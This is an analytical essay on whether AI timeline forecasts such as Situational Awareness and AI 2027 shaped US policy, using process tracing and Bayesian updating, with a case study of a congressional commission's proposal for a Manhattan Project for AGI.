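# How AI timeline and risk forecasts influenced policy and research agendas, and how such influence can be shown

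## The forecasts and what it means for them to have influence

AI forecasts are published estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to do serious harm. Forecasts of the date are usually called timelines, and many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than the best humans in nearly every field. Since 2020, a handful of these forecasts have become known well beyond the specialists who wrote them, and people on every side of the AI debate now credit or blame them for decisions by governments, companies and research funders.

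The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes one of the boldest such claims. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of the AI 2027 scenario, said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Marcus replied in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built "our entire national policy (such as it is) around an idea" unsupported by sound analysis. He pointed out that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario, that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about the revision, and that many of the scenario's talking points had also appeared in Washington's.

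For Marcus to be right, a decision-maker must have encountered the scenario, directly or second hand, and it must have changed what that person expected or wanted. The decision must also have come after the scenario appeared in April 2025 and been different because of it. The dates alone rule out "entire". The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell Donald Trump that America had to win "the AI War". A narrower claim, about particular decisions from spring 2025 onwards, could still be true.

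### The four forecasts

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The report is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is more than 200 pages long, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra released it as a draft, warned that its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view", and asked readers not to spread the key graphs around.

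Cotra's method compares the computation required to train a transformative system with the computation available to the largest training run in a given year. Nobody knows the required amount, so she took several guesses from biology, such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation that animal brains performed over evolutionary history, and weighted them into a single distribution. The available amount depends on spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress (methods that get more out of each operation). The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the available amount has overtaken the required amount by then. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

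Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to the assumed growth rate of usable computation. Cotra's model and a 2023 successor put it at about 3.6-fold a year, while later data from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold. Computation had to grow by something like twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and so has a stake in short timelines, but readers can check this arithmetic themselves.

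In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, self-published *Situational Awareness* online, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). According to Fortune (2025), he seemed to most people to come from nowhere. He also counted orders of magnitude, but with no biological target. He estimated that training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by about another half, which makes a ten-thousandfold gain over four years. He added the gains from "unhobbling", or turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and work alone. He argued that a jump of similar size had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4), so another should follow by 2027. A critic at the national security law site Lawfare called the school-age comparison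 a leap of faith, and the argument relies on it heavily. Aschenbrenner also argued that AI companies must secure their secrets and that the free world must stay ahead of China, and he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, as a story in dated episodes. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. The published version has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and they say that neither is a recommendation. The title uses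 the year they thought most likely for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences for their own estimates. The surveys contain no argument about computation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people. Those asked about timing gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team also asked, in a separate set of questions, how likely advanced AI was to lead to a very bad outcome.

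### What counts as influence

A forecast influenced a decision if the decision would have been different had the forecast never appeared. The difference may be in the decision's content, funding or timing. We can't observe what would have happened if, for example, Aschenbrenner had not published his essay, so every claim of influence is an inference. One way to test such claims is process tracing, which means looking for the evidence that each step between forecast and decision should have left.

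The definition depends on whether the imagined history lacks only the document or also its ideas. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described the essay as a synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations". If that is right, those conversations would have gone on without the 165-page essay, and officials might have heard much the same from the people having them. Crediting "short timelines" with a policy is a much broader claim than crediting *Situational Awareness*, and evidence for the broad claim does little to support the narrow one.

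People arguing about influence also tend to conflate attention, changed belief, changed wording and changed decisions. Attention is the easiest to document. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a critical commentary, opens with the news that Ivanka Trump had reshared Aschenbrenner's essay. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. Both events show that a forecast reached people near power, but not that it changed anyone's expectations.

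A forecast can change people's beliefs without changing policy. The same commentary, for example, accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but argues for cooperation with China, the opposite of what he wanted. A forecast can also change the wording of speeches without changing beliefs or policy, since speechwriters readily pick up phrases. Marcus's remark about talking points is evidence of a change in wording, but he uses it to support a claim about decisions. I count a budget line, a grant, a hire or an executive order as a changed decision, as well as a law, provided the decision would have been different without the forecast.

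### Deciding, thinking and justifying

The sociologist Carol Weiss studied how US officials used social science. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out the kinds of use she distinguished. Officials make *instrumental* use of research when they apply it directly to a decision, and *conceptual* use when it changes how they think about a problem. They make *tactical* use of it when they cite it to defend a position, often one they already held for other reasons. Tactical use overlaps with what other scholars call *symbolic* use.

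Each of the three uses has a counterpart in AI forecasting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the reasoning behind an instrumental use. If transformative AI is close, it will probably resemble today's systems, so safety research on those systems is worth more, and a funder might move money accordingly. One reader made conceptual use of Cotra's forecast, commenting under her post that "all discussion of AI timelines should begin there" but disagreeing with her about the inputs, and so adopted her framework without her date. The Lawfare critic warned of symbolic use, saying that if superintelligence is only a few years off, national security powers "can justify nearly anything".

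Weiss thought direct use of research was rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper, lists conditions for it, including a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that arrive in time and don't conflict with strong political interests. AI forecasts lack that clarity. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about automating all tasks, and 2116 when they asked about all occupations. Weiss expected research to influence policy mostly through ideas that slowly change how officials define problems, and she warned that bad ideas can spread this way just as easily.

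The categories are hard to apply to real people, and the committee doubts that officials themselves can say which use they are making of a piece of research. Symbolic use can also affect outcomes. A minister who has already settled on a programme might quote a forecast and win over a reluctant treasury, in which case the forecast affected the outcome without changing the minister's mind. If the programme would have gone through anyway, quoting the forecast changed nothing.

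### Rival explanations

Three other causes could produce a decision that looks as if a forecast influenced it. The most obvious is a capability shock, a sudden public advance in what AI can do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the standard examples, and they changed forecasters' views along with everyone else's. The forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task shifted by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A government that acted later in 2024 and quoted the 2023 survey, published that January, may have been reacting to the same chatbots as the respondents rather than to the survey itself.

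Older political aims are another. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, assembled a planning exercise in 2022, two years before Aschenbrenner's essay, on how an AI arms race with China might go, possibly including the arrival of AGI. Aschenbrenner's readers in Washington already saw China as a rival, though he may have told them how soon that rivalry would matter.

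A forecast and a policy decision can also share a cause. If company insiders persuade a forecaster and an official separately, the forecast and the policy will match even if the official never reads the forecast. AI 2027 shows how this could happen. It opens by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted AGI within five years, and officials hear from those executives too. Aschenbrenner listed "SF-gossip" among his sources. Lifland records in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI.

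A related mistake is to credit a forecast with causing a policy because it predicted that policy. In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, Kokotajlo predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, which came the next year. This is evidence of his judgement as a forecaster, but very weak evidence that a post on a web forum caused the controls. The same caution applies to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project.

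### Three views of what happened

Those who think forecasts drove policy can argue that a new model shows only what AI can do now, while preparing for superintelligence in 2028 requires a claim about 2028. Warnings can also influence lawmakers without the release of a new model. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reported that a resigning Anthropic researcher had "jolted awake" some lawmakers by saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The senators were already working on their bill, so the warning may have sped it up or won it votes rather than inspired it.

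The argument that AI capabilities, rather than forecasts, drove policy rests on timing. Cotra's report was public for more than two years before ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues place the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same period as early moves towards AI regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union, before *Situational Awareness* or AI 2027 was published. Two well-publicised open letters on AI safety also appeared in that period, so it isn't a clean test of the argument. By 2026 Congress had plenty of AI issues to discuss that didn't depend on a timeline. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) was prepared for a House hearing on how frontier models and AI coding tools are reshaping cybersecurity, which a legislator can worry about without having an opinion on AGI.

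On the remaining view, officials and companies picked the forecasts that suited them from a range running from 2027 into the next century. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), an opinion piece from the American left, treats Aschenbrenner's essay as a road map for a new cold war and the race story as the industry's way of avoiding regulation. The piece is polemical, but the suspicion behind it can be checked. Aschenbrenner wrote both that controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem and that the free world must prevail. Officials persuaded by the essay should have taken up both points, while those who only wanted support for their own position would have quoted the race with China and left out the control problem.

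## How process tracing tests a claim of influence

In 1979 the political scientist Alexander George borrowed the term "process tracing" from cognitive psychology, where it described ways of studying the intermediate steps in a person's thinking. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing* (2015), explain his version with a row of fifty fallen dominoes. To find out whether the first domino brought down the last or somebody bumped the table, you can ask whether anyone heard them fall one after another and look at how they are lying. When someone claims that a forecast influenced a policy, the forecast and the policy are already known, and the argument is about what happened in between.

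Beach and Pedersen's *Process-Tracing Methods* (2013) distinguishes three variants of the method, for testing an existing theory, building a new one or explaining a single outcome. Arguments over AI forecasts mostly call for testing, since people like Marcus have already proposed a cause. A researcher then works out what else should be true if they are right and looks for evidence of it.

### The steps between forecast and decision

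In a hypothetical case, a ministry adopts a rule on AI that a forecast had recommended. An investigator can break the claim that the forecast led to the rule into five steps: publication, exposure, belief, drafting and decision.

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, Van Evera asks for evidence of each intermediate link, at the right time and place. His example is the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by starting forest fires whose smoke shut out the sun. If so, 65-million-year-old sediment should contain soot worldwide. According to Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), it does.

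Anything in the ministry's drafts from before the forecast began to circulate came from somewhere else. A forecast can circulate well before its publication, as AI 2027 did when many people commented on it before its release.

*Exposure* leaves briefing packs, meeting diaries and forwarded links, which are evidence of attention and no more.

*Belief* is the hardest step to document. Alan Jacobs, who wrote the chapter on ideas in Bennett and Checkel's book, points out that the important part happens inside people's heads and that politicians have good reasons to misdescribe it. He gives more weight to private discussions than to public statements, though even in private people choose arguments that will persuade their colleagues.

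What people leave unsaid can be more revealing. Jacobs studied the German officials who designed the first public pension scheme, in 1889. They thought of pensions as insurance and reasoned like actuaries, and the records never show them discussing whether a later government might raid the fund. Political misappropriation did wipe it out within thirty years. Even opponents of building up a fund failed to mention the risk, although doing so would have helped their case, which makes the silence hard to explain as tactics.

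A belief should also show up in more than one context. An official who really expects AGI by 2027 ought to have doubts about a computer procurement plan that delivers in 2034. If the official mentions the date only when asking for money for a programme they already favoured, symbolic use is the more likely explanation. Investigators can also compare colleagues, as Bennett did in a study of Soviet and Russian military interventions that Jacobs describes. The army as an organisation stood to gain from a war in Chechnya, but some of the fiercest opponents of that war within the military were veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan. In the ministry, the equivalent would be a difference between officials who had read the forecast and similar officials who hadn't.

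*Drafting* leaves successive versions of the text, which can show when a clause was added and who was working on the text at the time. Jacobs uses this kind of sequence to explain why Britain chose in 1925 to pay pensions out of current revenue. Ministers had first proposed building up a fund. A committee of civil servants rejected the idea because they didn't trust politicians to leave the money alone, and the option then disappeared from the record. An electoral explanation looks weak because the ministers, who had elections to win, had proposed the less popular option. Jacobs cautions that civil servants may reject something because they expect their ministers to reject it later.

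A *decision* leaves minutes, submissions and lists of rejected options. The most useful evidence would be an earlier refusal. If the minister had rejected the same rule a year before, and the forecast was the only relevant change since, the forecast becomes a much more plausible cause of the decision.

### The four tests

Van Evera grades evidence by how certain we should be of finding it if the claim is true, and by how hard it would be to explain otherwise. These can be written as two probabilities, the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. His four tests combine high and low values of the two. The table below uses invented numbers for the ministry case, and its last two columns show the effect on the odds that the forecast mattered.

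| Test | Example | Chance if the forecast mattered | Chance if it did not | Odds if found | Odds if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister mentions short timelines in a speech that month | 0.4 | 0.25 | × 1.6 | × 0.8 |
| Hoop | Someone on the drafting team had seen the forecast before the team settled the text | 0.99 | 0.5 | × 2 | × 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | A drafter quotes the forecast in an email about the rule | 0.2 | 0.01 | × 20 | × 0.8 |
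| Doubly decisive | Full minutes show the minister reversing an earlier refusal because of the forecast | 0.95 | 0.01 | × 95 | × 0.05 |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a claim, but passing does little to support it. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence does little to weaken it, since most murderers are not caught holding the gun. Doubly decisive evidence, such as a bank camera recording of the robbers' faces, is rare. Van Evera concedes that most of the evidence people work with is straw in the wind.

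Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the same tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a claim, and he warns against taking the categories rigidly. He illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer dies with an odd surgical knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun if it is so unusual that it could only be for injuring the horse, but a straw in the wind if it is only a little strange. Similarly, an official's copy of *Situational Awareness* is stronger evidence of influence if nobody else in the office had heard of it than if everyone there was sent a copy.

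Some later writers propose softening or dropping the test labels. Barrenechea and Mahoney's *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* treats the tests as zones in a continuous space. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the classification is unnecessary, because evidence differs in degree and its probabilities if the claim is true and if it is false already give that degree. An example from Bennett supports their view. He illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, which makes the evidence only four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Such evidence is useful but too weak to settle the claim on its own.

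### Bayes' rule and the invented case

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. Fairfield and Charman use the version for odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the forecast mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

In symbols, H is the hypothesis that the forecast mattered, R is the rival hypothesis that it did not, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given":

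P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence does not help in choosing between the two hypotheses.

Suppose an observer puts the odds that the forecast mattered at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, before comparing the rule with the forecast. This is a reasonable starting point if ministries write most of their rules for other reasons.

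The observer then finds that the content matches. If the forecast mattered, the chance of a match is 0.9, since even a persuaded official may have to compromise. If it didn't, the chance is still 0.6, because many other people were recommending the same thing. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds that the forecast mattered from 1:3 to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

The next piece of evidence is the drafter's email quoting the forecast. Drafters often leave no such email even when a document has persuaded them, so the probability of finding one is only 0.2 if the forecast mattered. If it didn't, the probability is 0.01. The ratio is 20, which raises the odds that the forecast mattered from 1:2 to 10:1, or about 91%.

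The observer's search has a 0.8 chance of finding no email if the claim is true, and a 0.99 chance if it is false. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.81, from 0.5 to 1 down to about 0.4 to 1, which lowers the claim's probability by only four percentage points, to 29%.

The email accounts for almost all of the change in the observer's estimate. The match raises it only from 25% to 33%. Marcus's observation about shared talking points is the same kind of evidence as the match, and so is the resemblance between Aschenbrenner's predictions and a US commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. A resemblance is stronger evidence when few other people were proposing the same thing, because the probability of seeing it without any influence is then lower than 0.6.

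Fairfield and Charman also convert likelihood ratios to decibels, the scale used for loudness, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm. This lets them add the weights of evidence instead of multiplying ratios. The starting odds are −4.8 decibels, the match adds 1.8 and the email adds 13, for a total of 10. They suggest calling evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, which is a ratio of a thousand to one. By that standard, the email is strong evidence but well short of decisive.

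In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) build the counterfactual into the calculation by sorting cases according to what would happen with and without the cause. In their terms, borrowed from medicine, a "destined" patient recovers with or without treatment, while a "beneficial" case recovers only if treated. For the ministry, the question is whether its rule was destined, meaning that the ministry would have adopted it anyway. Fairfield and Charman find this sorting cumbersome for a single case and prefer to compare the competing explanations directly.

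### When pieces of evidence overlap

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if 0.2 and 0.01 are the chances of finding the email *given that the content matches*. The calculation above assumed that the match made no difference to these chances.

Suppose instead that drafters write such emails only when the text matches the forecast. The email then implies the match, so counting both would count the same evidence twice. Leaving out the match's factor of 1.5 gives odds of 20 to 3, or a probability of 87% instead of 91%. The error is small here because the match was weak evidence.

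Treating related pieces of evidence as independent can greatly overstate the odds that a forecast mattered. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 after one drafter's email is found to quote a passage from the forecast. If a second drafter's email quotes the same passage and the observer multiplies by another 20, the odds rise to 200 to 1, or 99.5%. But if the second drafter copied the quotation from the first, that email was likely to exist whether or not the forecast mattered, and the odds should stay close to 10 to 1. Fairfield and Charman treated interviews with a former president of Chile and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence because the two men had presumably talked to each other and shared an analysis.

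Overlap between sources is easy to miss when they look different. A newspaper might report that a scenario had impressed the White House, and an aide might later recall the same thing. Both accounts could come from a single conversation, or the aide may have read the newspaper. Bennett and Checkel recommend looking for different kinds of evidence and no longer collecting one kind when more of it wouldn't change anyone's mind.

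### Who chose the numbers?

Fairfield and Charman accept the objection that the 0.01 is made up. Physicists can often derive such probabilities from a theory of their instruments, but nobody has a theory of how often civil servants quote forecasts. Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, because the ends of the range are also arbitrary.

An investigator can vary the numbers to see how the conclusion changes. The table shows the probability that the forecast mattered, given both the match and the email, for different starting odds and different chances that the email would exist even if the forecast had not mattered.

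| Starting odds | Email at 0.01 if the forecast did not matter | Email at 0.05 | Email at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 97% | 86% | 75% |
| 1 to 3 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 to 9 | 77% | 40% | 25% |

Someone who thinks drafters routinely add famous forecasts to their memos for show will choose 0.10 and end up at 50%, starting from the same odds as the observer who reached 91%. The two disagree about how common symbolic use is, and they can investigate that, for instance by taking rules whose origins are well documented and counting how often drafters quoted reports that had played no part. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, relays Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes researchers' existing judgements more transparent. This seems right, and it is a better argument for the method than precision, because the 91% is only as good as the guesses behind it.

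Researchers may also be tempted to choose the numbers after seeing the email. Bennett and Checkel advise setting out what each explanation predicts before looking at the evidence. In his 1997 book, Van Evera objects to making anything like this a fixed rule, because researchers nearly always know something about their data beforehand. He would rather rely on professional honesty. Anyone studying AI 2027 today already knows that Vance mentioned it, so predicting that he would can't test an explanation. Researchers can still write down what they expect to find in records they haven't seen.

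### More than one cause

The calculation compares "the forecast mattered" with "it did not", but the second covers many different explanations. Fairfield and Charman show why that matters with a murder case in which suspect A's glove is found at the scene. The glove is evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist on naming the rival explanations and calculating the odds of the claim against each.

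Fairfield and Charman did this for Fairfield's earlier study of a real decision, Chile's 2005 abolition of a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. She had argued that the president made the subsidy too politically damaging for the right-wing opposition to defend by publicly tying it to inequality during an election campaign. Government informants said that the coalition had considered the same measure during several earlier reforms and dropped it each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman gave this testimony a weight of 30 decibels against the theory that Chile's consensus-seeking party system explained the reform, since that system hadn't changed. They gave it only 3 decibels, or two to one, against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much at stake.

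The problem is harder when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the forecast persuaded the drafter, who said so in the email, but a new chatbot had alarmed the minister, who would have ordered the same rule anyway. Every step up to the draft took place, but the forecast made no difference to the decision. The email is just as likely in this case as in one where the forecast was essential, so it can't distinguish between them. If one in five of the matching rules that would have come about anyway involved a drafter persuaded in this way, the 0.01 becomes about 0.05, and the 91% falls to about 67%.

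Fairfield and Charman propose turning mixed causes into separate, mutually exclusive hypotheses, such as "mostly the forecast", "both about equally" and "mostly the chatbot". In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier also recommends thinking harder about rival explanations that can be true together. Separating the hypotheses makes the problem visible and directs an investigator to the minister's instructions instead of more emails from drafters. It doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers become unmanageable for all but fairly simple causal stories. Their analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

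*Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, guidance from the development research institute IIED, warns that the method can show how a cause worked but cannot estimate the size of its net effect. Estimating the size requires comparing many decisions, for which researchers use tools such as statistical tests of timing.

### Secret and missing records

Many of the records that could settle a claim about AI policy are classified, deleted or in private messages. Failing to find such a record counts less against the claim when researchers were unlikely to find it even if it existed.

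In the ministry case, the 0.2 could consist of a 0.5 chance that a persuaded drafter wrote the email and a 0.4 chance that the ministry has released it. The 0.01 would then be 0.025 × 0.4, where 0.025 is the chance that an unpersuaded drafter wrote it. If the whole archive were open and the email still wasn't there, the probability that the forecast mattered would fall from 33% to about 20%, compared with 29% when only some of the records are public. If the archive is sealed, failing to find the email leaves the probability at 33%. Nor can the archive provide evidence to raise it, so confidence that the forecast had influence isn't justified.

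This assumes that the ministry releases records regardless of their content. Officials who want to look far-sighted might publish the email about the forecast and hold back the ones about a lobbyist's visit. Explicit probabilities don't help unless the investigator accounts for selective release, and interviews with the officials may be biased in the same way. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating "the adviser said that X happened" as the evidence, and asking how likely the adviser would be to say it under each explanation.

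One partial remedy is to predict what the closed records will show. Checkel did this when he studied how officials in international organisations came to adopt shared norms. Using interviews and the documents he could get, he wrote down what he expected had happened in the meetings, and newly declassified minutes later supported his predictions. Someone who believes *Situational Awareness* changed a particular decision could do the same now by naming the officials whose memos should mention it and the month the mentions should begin.

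## Government documents and the Manhattan Project proposal for AGI

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a congressional commission advised the United States to race for AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project and made the same comparison, so his essay is an obvious possible source of the idea. This claim of influence is easier to check than most because the commission publishes its hearings, findings and endnotes.

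Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for American security. It can advise Congress but can't spend money or make law. All 12 members voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The members chose ten as the most important and listed the AGI programme first. The ten don't follow the order of the chapters they come from, so the members probably put the programme first deliberately.

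### The recommendation

The commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of the queue. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells and anything else the project needed, down to industrial transformers. He added that the government couldn't seize private assets.

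The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that a system only as good as people at everything would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, so nobody could tell when the programme had succeeded.

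Aschenbrenner defined AGI differently, as models that could do the work of an AI researcher. The commission's recommendation contains only one of his main arguments, the race with China. It has no date for AGI and nothing about securing AI companies' secrets or controlling AI. The missing date especially counts against the claim that the policy came from a timeline forecast.

The two proposals share a design. Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies might end up working for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, and the commission also had contracts in mind. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the US government buys most of its weapons that way. The commission could also have drawn on a more recent model. In September 2024, while the commission was finishing its report, the White House met AI, chip and data-centre companies to discuss building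 data centres faster. The commission mentions the meeting in its chapter on technology, and its recommendation names nearly the same kinds of company.

### The evidence on China

The recommendation belongs to USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), whose section on AI has about 250 endnotes. None cites Aschenbrenner. Most cite newspapers, think tanks, Chinese government documents and testimony to the commission.

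The section is fairly reassuring about the American position. The commission found the United States ahead in most of what AI requires, including advanced chips, computing power and models. It cited one estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders interviewed by The New York Times in early 2024 said China was at least a year behind on models, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said it was two years behind.

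Some evidence pointed the other way. By June 2024, some analysts thought that models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu had matched GPT-4 on certain measures. China's share of the world's elite AI researchers rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. The commission also described China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its army's interest in the technology. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts sampled from 2020, 119 were directly related to AI, most often for autonomous vehicles.

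The commission offered no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, though a reader could reasonably conclude from all this that China was catching up in AI and that the United States should worry about its lead. Ball and Lovely both searched the almost 800-page report and found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommends pursuing it. Even the chapter's closing discussion of what the competition means for the United States covers chips, open models and cloud computing without mentioning AGI.

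Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely asked why the evidence for this wasn't in the report, and Helberg didn't reply to his request for comment. Lovely also listed technical errors, such as mentioning a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and calling OpenAI, a company, a "closed model". He mistakenly wrote that the whole report has 344 endnotes, when this chapter alone has more than 600. That error doesn't affect his main point, which readers can check by searching the text for "AGI".

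Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. In a comment that Lovely added to the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern supported him by relaying an account from the physicist Steve Hsu, usually a hawk on China, who had met Chinese investors and officials and found no interest in an AI arms race. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or so if it won the race.

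The gap between the chapter and the recommendation suggests that the idea came from outside the commission's research on AI. Ball thought the passage read like an insertion, perhaps by some of the members to test reactions. Part of his evidence was the odd phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", which MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, also quoted. The commission's published files now have "surpass", so either someone corrected the word or two versions circulated. A late insertion could equally have come from a commissioner who had read *Situational Awareness* over the summer or from one who had wanted such a programme for years.

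Ball also listed questions that the commission had left open: who would run the project, whether the AI companies would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could work on it, and whether the government would release AGI to the public or keep it. He doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, since China might build giant data centres faster. Aschenbrenner had written at length about power supplies, secrecy and how the companies might be brought together. A commissioner working from his essay could have found at least some answers there, but none of them appear in the report.

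### Kuiken and Helberg

In an interview with Axios in early 2025, Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, referred to what he told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table". This is good evidence that he proposed it within the commission, since he was describing his own actions in front of a fellow commissioner, Randall Schriver.

Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China could at any time turn out to be further ahead than they thought, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Helberg, in his statement to Reuters, claimed to know that China was racing, but Kuiken thought the United States should act because it might not know. Kuiken's argument doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive or evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, which may be why the report contains no such evidence.

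Kuiken gave one reason that concerned the technology itself, saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". The heads of the leading AI companies had been saying publicly for some time that they were building it. Before joining the commission, Kuiken was national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who brought company heads to the Capitol for private forums on AI in late 2023. Kuiken could easily have heard about AGI before *Situational Awareness* came out. If he got the idea from the company heads, he and Aschenbrenner were drawing on the same source.

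Aschenbrenner doesn't come up in the published interview, but it's an edited excerpt in which the interviewer doesn't ask what Kuiken had been reading. People also often forget where they picked up an idea. The omission is therefore only weak evidence against the essay's influence.

When asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and added that there were risks to confront along the way. Aschenbrenner would have agreed with that preference, but Kuiken did not address the technical problem of control. Either he had never come across the warning about it in Aschenbrenner's essay, or the warning had made little impression on him.

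Helberg had stated his views before the essay appeared. On February 1, 2024, he co-chaired the commission's hearing on technology, and his opening statement is in the transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (USCC, 2024). He argued that China has four times America's population, so it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military if it merely caught up in technology. He said, "So parity means the West is losing." He also described AI as a "factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, which is close to a description of AGI, although he didn't use the term in the statement.

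Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, wanted technological dominance to be America's "north star". A year later Kuiken called the AGI programme a "strategic North Star project". Kuiken's wording is closer to Helberg's than to Aschenbrenner's, but this doesn't prove that Helberg influenced the recommendation, since both men were probably using a stock phrase.

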